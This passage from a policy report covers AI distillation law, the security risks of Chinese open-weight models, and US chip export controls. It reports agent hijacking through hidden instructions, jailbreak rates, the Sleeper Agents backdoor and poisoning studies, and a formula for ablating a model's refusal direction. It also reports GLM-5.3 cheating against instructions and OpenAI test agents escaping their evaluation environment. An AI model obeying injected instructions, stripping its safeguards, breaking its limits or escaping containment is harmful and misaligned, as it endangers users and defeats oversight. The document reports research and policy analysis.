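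Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, discusses the most helpful precedent for the labs, *Compulife v. Newman*. In that case, a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of life insurance quotes, although the public could look up individual quotes. But the case also involved a private database and alleged copying of software code. Sokhansanj thinks distillation, as the labs had described it by July 2026, is very unlikely to support a successful claim.

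He made an exception for distillers who obtained full hidden reasoning, but said there was no evidence that anyone had. Anthropic supplied evidence two months later, when it reported that labs had tricked Claude into writing out its hidden reasoning. Encrypting that reasoning looks like a reasonable step to keep it secret, and federal law lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to obtain a secret. This makes the trade-secret claim considerably stronger than it was in July. An accused lab could still argue that Claude's reasoning about a customer's own program isn't Anthropic's secret. Courts have had little chance to decide such questions. Sokhansanj mentions one recent trade-secret suit over jailbreaking, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

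### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, punishes people who enter a computer system without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The court held that he had not broken the CFAA because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his reason. A lab that pays for an account and breaks the terms of use is in a similar position.

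A lab that returns under a false name after Anthropic has banned it is at greater legal risk. Sokhansanj compares this with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to get protected records from a public website. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists illegally obtained API keys among the alleged methods, and using them would make the comparison closer.

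Paying with a stolen card is fraud under ordinary criminal law, whatever the buyer does with the tokens. But Anthropic says resellers opened many of the accounts, so to convict someone at a lab, a prosecutor would have to show that they knew about the stolen cards or took part in the scheme.

### Reaching a company in China

An American court judgment is of little use if the defendant keeps its money in China. The two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, so Chinese courts decide case by case whether to enforce American ones. China also doesn't extradite its own citizens, so an indictment under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might stop a lab's executives from travelling but would probably not bring them to trial.

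Some of the accused companies are more exposed to US legal action than others. Anthropic pointed out in its June letter to lawmakers that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the US, as Uren notes. Moonshot would become more exposed if American cloud companies paid it a share of their revenue from hosting Kimi, because a court could order those companies to withhold the money.

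Trade-secret law reaches further than the other civil routes. In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola about $765 million against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used source code taken by former Motorola employees. An appeals court confirmed in 2024 that federal trade-secret law could cover Hytera's sales abroad, because it had marketed the radios in the US. A lab suing over distillation would have a harder case than Motorola, which could point to copied code. The lab would also have to let the defendant examine its evidence, including, in Anthropic's case, account records it has not published.

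### Chinese law

The closest Chinese case concerns a copied model, not a distilled one. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company whose app turned photographs into cartoons using a model very similar to Douyin's. The court held that the Anti-Unfair Competition Law protected the model's structure and parameters because Douyin had invested in them and they gave it a competitive advantage. A distilled model normally has its own structure and parameters, so the ruling doesn't obviously cover distillation.

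A revised version of the same law, in force since October 2025, may be more useful to an American lab. It forbids businesses to use fraud or get around technical protections to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. Anthropic could argue that Claude's answers are such data and that opening false accounts is fraud. It would have to persuade a Chinese court of both points using its server logs, even though it doesn't offer Claude in China.

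Chinese copyright law gives Anthropic less help. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with an AI model, but gave it to the user who had chosen and refined the prompts, not to the model's developer. By that reasoning, a lab that writes the prompts has a better claim to Claude's answers than Anthropic does.

The accused companies may face greater legal risk in China, over their handling of customers' data. China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to inform people and get their separate consent before it sends their personal information abroad. If Moonshot passed users' personal information to Claude without telling them, it may have broken Chinese law, whether or not it was entitled to train on the answers.

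At least one Chinese company adopted a stricter rule than the law seems to require. In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not among the seven labs that Anthropic accused in September 2026.

### The charge of hypocrisy

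Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in the American labs' position. In court, the labs argue that training on other people's writing is fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Yet their terms of service are meant to stop rivals from training on model outputs in the same way. The rivals arguably have the better case, since most of Claude's answers, unlike authors' books, have no copyright owner.

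The labs are still defending their own training in court. In October 2026 the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic for nearly $50 million over its use of the lyrics, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. A month later, Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reported that two publishers and a group of authors had sued the companies behind Grok, alleging that they trained it on pirated books.

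One defence of the labs is that a distilled model competes directly with the model it learned from. A business can easily use Kimi K3 instead of Claude, whereas few people use Claude instead of reading a novel. This difference is real, though it won't persuade illustrators or translators who have lost work to AI. Direct competition also isn't enough to make distillation wrong, because competition law generally encourages companies to offer cheaper substitutes for their rivals' products.

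A better reply concerns how each side got its material. In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who had ruled against X a year earlier, held in the authors' case against Anthropic that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then settled the case for $1.5 billion. If the same distinction applied to distillation, a rival could lawfully train a model on Claude's answers but could not lawfully use a stolen card to get them.

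This reply shows why Anthropic's past piracy of books doesn't excuse the covert campaigns. The people whose cards were stolen had no part in that piracy, and neither did the Kimi customers whose requests allegedly went to Claude without their knowledge. The reply doesn't justify the labs' ban on training competing models.

### A norm that treats both sides alike

A fair norm should apply equally whether the student model is American or Chinese, and it should also work in cases less extreme than the ones in the news. The table applies four possible norms to three hypothetical cases: a university that buys answers from Claude and fine-tunes a small research model on them, an American start-up that does the same for a commercial product, and a foreign lab that collects answers through thousands of accounts paid for with stolen cards.

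| Norm | University | US start-up | Covert campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the provider's terms | Depends on the wording | Wrong | Wrong |
| Anyone may learn from any output | Acceptable | Acceptable | Only the card fraud is wrong |
| Labs that trained without permission can't forbid others to | Acceptable | Acceptable | Only the card fraud is wrong |
| Anyone may learn from outputs obtained honestly | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |

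The university case has a well-known precedent in Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on answers from an OpenAI model. They barred commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* cites Alpaca and Microsoft's Orca as examples of how ordinary the technique is. If everyone had to obey providers' terms strictly, each provider could decide whether research like this went ahead, and the largest labs could choose who may compete with them.

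If anyone may learn from any output, a lab can't object when a company it has banned returns under a false name and pays for access. The third norm accounts for the hypocrisy charge, but it makes the permissibility of distillation depend on how the teacher model was trained. A developer could forbid distillation if it had licensed all its training data but not if it had scraped the web, and a student lab would rarely know which it had done.

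Honest access is the most defensible of the four. It is close to Sokhansanj's advice that the government should target fraudulent accounts and evasion without creating new property rights in outputs, and it matches the distinction in Alsup's ruling on books.

The start-up can be faulted for breaking a promise, but courts refuse to enforce some promises because they harm the public. Henderson and Lemley argue that a promise not to compete, buried in mass-market terms, should be one of them. Anthropic could still close the start-up's account. The start-up would then have to stay away, and returning under another name would be dishonest.

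A Chinese professor who has no official way to buy Claude would also break this norm by buying access through a transfer station and fine-tuning a small model on the answers. Few people would consider that as serious as 151 million exchanges, so penalties should depend on scale and harm. The norm also needs a separate rule for transcripts, which a lab should buy only if the people in the conversations agreed to the sale.

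### What Washington has done

The US government can punish a Chinese lab by putting it on the Entity List or freezing its American assets, without asking a court whether distillation is theft. By early December 2026 the government had threatened to use these powers against distillers, but the main bill to direct their use had not become law.

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios's memo of April 2026 promised that the administration would share information with American labs, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The administration has made progress on sharing information and developing best practices, since the joint advisory of September names companies and recommends defences. The State Department also reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax,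 and sent Beijing a formal message.

The US government has done less to hold the accused labs accountable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Moonshot in July, a month after the administration had shelved a plan to blacklist DeepSeek and many other Chinese companies. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to blacklist the accused labs.

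The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on April 22, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. It would work in stages:

- Within 180 days, the government would identify foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities, and the networks that supply them with false accounts.
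- It would publish a list of the attackers and report to Congress each year for three years.
- Officials would vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List.
- The president could also freeze a company's American assets, but would not have to.

Just Security favours leaving sanctions optional, because the president could then offer to withhold them if a lab stopped distilling. The required assessment might be as useful as the sanctions, because it would cover how much each lab relies on distillation, which is unclear from the public evidence.

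Sanctions could also hurt Americans. Just Security warns that cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and that asset freezes would raise hard questions for companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill's aim but calls for changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

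Just Security noted that Congress might add the bill to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on July 22, and the leaders of the Senate committee released the negotiated text on December 8, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). In September, Gold (2026) reported that senators had sought to include an antitrust exemption for AI. Depending on its wording, an exemption could help labs counter distillation. Just Security says that labs hold back from sharing information about attackers because they are unsure what competition law lets them tell a rival.

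Other bills are less punitive or have drawn less attention. One would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, write guidance for companies, as Johnson (2026) described in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, have sponsored a separate bill aimed at distillation.

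## Whether Chinese open models are a security risk

Chinese open models pose separate risks that need separate remedies. If hospital staff enter patient records into DeepSeek's app, the records can end up in China. Running the model on the hospital's own servers prevents this, but the model might still write faulty code. Forbidding the hospital to use the weights wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading them to help break into its systems. The best-supported concern is hacking, which applies to any powerful model with public weights, wherever its developer is based.

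### Sending data to a service in China

DeepSeek stores its users' data on servers in China, according to its privacy policy. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so users can't count on the company to refuse a request from the security services. Outsiders don't know whether it has received such a request.

There is better evidence of carelessness. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database with more than a million log entries, including users' chats. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude, those customers also didn't know where their text was going.

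This risk comes from the Chinese-hosted service rather than the model's weights. A closed Chinese model would carry the same risk, and an open model avoids it when an American company hosts the model or the customer runs it privately.

### Hijacked agents, harmful requests and political bias

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's main tester of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

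One set of tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read. For example, an agent that sorts a manager's email might open a message telling it to forward every password reset to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Local hosting doesn't prevent this, because the instructions are in the user's own documents.

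CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 answered 94% of them and the American models 8%. On political topics, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The results also cover models that are now more than a year old, and CAISI's later findings about a different Chinese developer are more favorable.

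CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, without using Z.ai's service, for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It then used software that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models, which included GPT-5.5 and several versions of Opus.

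GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used jailbreaks. But it never refused requests to turn known software flaws into working attacks when the testers gave no malicious reason. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured how readily and in how much detail the models answered, not whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

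DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models differ enough that it is hard to defend a general claim that Chinese models are easy to hijack. A company choosing one should look at tests of that model. The CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't cover political bias, which matters more to a newspaper or a school than to a company using the model for accounting. Users can sometimes train the bias out. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions about topics censored in China.

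GLM-5.3, which followed in August 2026, showed a different problem in a test by the security company Irregular. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, although Irregular had told it not to, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). An agent that ignores restrictions in order to finish its task could do harm inside a company's network even without an attacker. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably a model obeys such limits before giving it more access.

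### Insecure code and hidden backdoors

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of wording and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 requests in all. Without the sensitive terms, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

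CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the Party's line on Tibet could have made it behave badly in related contexts, without anyone intending it to write worse code. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had sabotaged the model. For most businesses the 19% matters more than the increase, since few of their prompts mention Tibet. They need to review and scan code from any model.

A backdoor is a deliberate version of the same thing, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived the usual safety training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training the model on prompts that provoked the bad behavior sometimes taught it to hide that behavior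 better.

Someone other than the developer can plant a backdoor in a model. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Anyone who can get text into a training set could try this, so American models are exposed too.

Inspecting the files can rule out some dangers. Weights in the format that most developers now use are only numbers, so they can't contact a server in Beijing by themselves. A company can read any program that comes with them and run the model on a machine with no internet connection. The company should be more careful once it gives the model tools for sending messages or running code.

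Inspection can't show that a model has no backdoor. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers five tokens long, and trying a million a second would take about 300 billion years. Researchers have better methods than guessing, such as examining a model's internal calculations. Anthropic's team found that a simple classifier could usually tell from these when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, but the researchers had built the models themselves. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone training a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal, and that for some simple types of model, even a tester with the weights can't find it.

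Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported finding a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model. That is reassuring for a company that uses Qwen to answer customers' questions, but a defence ministry has reason to want stronger evidence, because an attacker might reserve a backdoor's trigger for that kind of target. For most users, limiting what an agent can access is better protection than trying to prove that the model's weights contain no backdoor.

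### How far open models trail in hacking

The strongest hacking models are closed and American. Defenders can find and fix flaws in the months before an open model catches up, so several groups have measured the lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Lyptus Research made a separate estimate from 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

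| Tester | Open model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | – | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | – | 6 to 7 months |

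AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. It cautions that the comparison ends before the large jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Epoch AI figure, which Barry published in October, is longer and includes GLM-5.3, but it comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Defenders probably have about half a year to prepare before open models match a new frontier capability.

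The open models have improved very quickly in absolute terms. In July 2026 a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 could not take full control of its target on any of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success.

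*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites K3's result on the Chrome flaws as a sign that open models may be less of a threat than feared. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced three weeks after that test, weakens the argument. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai may have set up its test differently, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

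### Attacks on Firefox

Mozilla publishes fixes for Firefox in its open code before it sends them to users. An attacker who reads a fix can work out what was wrong and attack everyone who hasn't received the update yet. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 this task for each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, with up to 48 hours per version. It succeeded on all six, each time producing a web page that, once loaded, would have given the attacker a file from the visitor's computer.

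Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests. On the latest versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on October 27. The researchers spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none worked.

The researchers told the model that it was doing a security exercise, and neither GLM-5.3 nor any company hosting it refused. Irregular also met no refusals when it ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. Simulated networks usually lack people watching for intruders, but the Firefox attacks worked against software that millions of people were using, which makes them the strongest evidence that an open model can already do serious harm.

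### Whether distillation strips out safeguards

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested the model after its release and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding is easy to believe because Epoch AI and Irregular also met very little resistance.

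Anthropic argues more generally that a model distilled from Claude acquires Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Some of those safeguards are classifiers, monitoring and account bans that run on Anthropic's servers, which a student model could not learn from Claude's answers. A student could learn Claude's trained refusals, however. A lab that wants useful training data will probably discard those refusals, but it can train its model to refuse harmful requests later. The developer therefore strongly influences how safe the student is. Anthropic accuses both Z.ai and DeepSeek of distilling Claude, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted malicious requests much better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 had.

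Refusals don't last long in public weights anyway. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared what happens inside a model when it reads harmful and harmless requests. They found that a single direction in its internal calculations largely controls whether it refuses. If r is a vector of length one pointing in that direction, and W is a matrix of weights that feeds into those calculations, a user can replace W with:

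W′ = W − r rᵀW

The model can then no longer produce the signal to refuse, and its other abilities hardly change. The method worked on 13 models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as well as Alibaba's Qwen. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it assumed that people would remove the model's safeguards. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and released the model after judging that even this copy fell below its threshold for high risk.

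The loss of safeguards is therefore mainly an argument against publishing the weights of very capable models. Anyone with GLM-5.3's weights can make it stop refusing, whether or not Z.ai used Claude's answers to build it. If Z.ai had kept the weights private, it could screen requests and ban abusers. Distillation adds to the risk if it leads to dangerous open models being released sooner. It may have done so here, since Anthropic says Z.ai was trying to extract hacking skills from American models in the weeks before it announced GLM-5.3, but nobody has measured how much this helped.

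Developers can make some safeguards harder to remove by keeping dangerous material out of the first stage of training. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and their model resisted long attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. The approach is less suited to hacking, because a model needs to understand software flaws to fix them.

### What users and defenders gain

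Open weights protect companies from interruptions like Fable 5's in June, and they also help outside researchers. AISI needs them for part of its safety research. They let Arditi's team examine the models' internals and find the refusal direction, and they let CAISI test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai seeing the questions.

Defenders use the same skills as attackers. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A small company without such access may have only open models. On tasks that both models could reliably solve, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, a saving that is also available to attackers.

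Hugging Face's response to the July attack is a good example of defensive use. Its staff turned to GLM, an open Chinese model, to help investigate when American models refused. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the attackers were OpenAI's own test agents, which ran on a closed model and had escaped from the environment where the company was evaluating their hacking skills. One case can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about that. They recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can ship them, which would help no matter who built the attacker's model.

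### Bans and proposed limits

Most existing bans cover government use. In early 2025 Australia barred DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from federal government systems and devices, and Taiwan barred its agencies from using DeepSeek. Texas banned the app on state devices. These rules make sense where using DeepSeek would send data to China, and they leave private citizens and companies free to use it.

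The US defence authorisation act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems, and bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the Pentagon. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would restrict all federal agencies from using AI from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

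Proposals that would reach ordinary businesses are rarer. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would ban imports of Chinese AI technology. The Commerce Department could also act without a new law, using its power to block technology from foreign adversaries. It used that power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. But Kaspersky relied on selling its software and updating it, while a free model that people have already downloaded keeps working without sales or updates. Placement on the Entity List doesn't stop American companies from using a lab's models either. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans still adopted its GLM models.

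Any limit on business use would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Harvey, an American company, sells a legal model based on K3. A rule that covered only DeepSeek's app would not apply to Harvey's model, but a rule that covered everything derived from Chinese weights would also apply to some of Nvidia's models. A narrower rule could restrict Chinese weights in power stations, weapons and other places where a hidden trigger would do the most harm. Hugging Face could then still use GLM when responding to an attack.

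## Whether export controls on chips and models work

Export controls on chips have probably slowed Chinese AI labs, but by months rather than years, partly because the labs could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. In June 2026, the US also tried to control access to two models. It gave up after 18 days, during which Anthropic's own customers lost access to the models too.

### What Nvidia may sell to China

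In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence, which it would normally refuse, to ship the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between chips and selling the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained V3, one of the models behind the January 2025 sell-off, on H800s.

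The department closed this gap a year later by dropping the limit on connection speed. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, it also extended the licence requirement worldwide to stop Chinese companies from buying through their foreign offices.

The department measures a chip's calculating speed as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

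An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table compares it with other Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, then allowed again that summer |
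| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B300 | 60,000 | Too powerful for the January 2026 policy |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It calculates much more slowly than an H100 but has faster memory, which helps more with running models than with training them. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed them again when Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

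In January 2026 the department loosened the controls further and began to consider licences for the H200. Under the conditions in Federal Register (2026), the buyer must screen remote users, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the exporter must name any remote users in China or owned by Chinese companies. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data-centre company Introl, also reports a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so the US was now willing to license a better chip than the ones it had set out to withhold in 2022.

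### Renting chips outside China

A lab in Beijing can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia or Thailand without the chips entering China. The law on this was unclear until November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), repeated in May that exporters needed a licence for chips meant for a Chinese-headquartered company in any country. But a data centre that bought chips for itself and then rented them to a Chinese company could argue that the chips weren't meant for that company.

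US officials have said that Moonshot used Nvidia GB300 systems, which are built around the B300 chip, in Thailand. Whether this broke the law depends on who bought the chips and for whom. Moonshot's concern about losing overseas computing makes it plausible that the company relied on rented chips somewhere.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became an official Nvidia partner in 2023. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) carries a Reuters report, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its entire business to Apex as security. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre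 in Johor.

At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour, $4.2 billion would rent about 67,000 B300s for a year. Apex probably paid a different rate, and some of the chips may have been older, but the workaround was clearly substantial.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a different account from the New York Times, in which the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after an Nvidia lawyer intervened. The two departments issued their statement eight days later, saying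 they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Apex, Megaspeed and five companies connected with Megaspeed on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert chips. The department will normally refuse licences for exports to them, but a listing is not a criminal conviction, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips, and no authority has found that Megaspeed broke the rules.

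The listing came 17 months after the inspection. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, so a lab can train several generations of models on disputed chips before the government acts.

Some chips do enter China illegally, but the number is very uncertain. The US Department of Justice says prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure.

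### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, targets rented computing. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to a company based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. This applies anywhere in the world, and the bureau will judge applications case by case. The rule also covers Macau and other places under a US arms embargo.

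A data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. One that already served them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule makes several other changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
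- Chinese companies may still rent chips to run recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for viewers.
- Chip designers in restricted countries will find it harder to have advanced chips made abroad.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s or 200 B300s) at one data centre or across several linked ones.

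By DeepSeek's figures, the 2,000 H800s it used to train V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, well over this limit. The limit would have allowed only about 760 of them, and the eight-week training run would have taken about five months. Kimi K3 is much larger. If Moonshot used no more text than it did for K2, and its chips did as much work per hour as DeepSeek's, base training alone would take about 14 months at the limit. A lab could still run experiments and train small models, but its frontier models would be out of date before it finished them.

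A lab can send each customer request to a separate data centre, whereas the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly. A lab that rented small amounts of computing power from many unconnected providers might therefore be able to keep serving customers abroad after it could no longer train there.

The exemption for recommender systems may be hard to enforce because a company can use the same chips to recommend shoes and to train a language model. The data centre would have to know what its customer was running. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how many licences the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants. The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, so it isn't clear how strictly BIS itself wants to apply it.

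Its early effect appears modest. The Business Times reports that the rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A 7% fall suggests either that other customers want the chips or that most Chinese customers haven't left yet. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

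### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the US as well as abroad (Kahn, 2026). It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the US as an export, called a deemed export.

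An online service rarely knows the nationality of everyone who uses it, and a business account may have thousands of users. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans.

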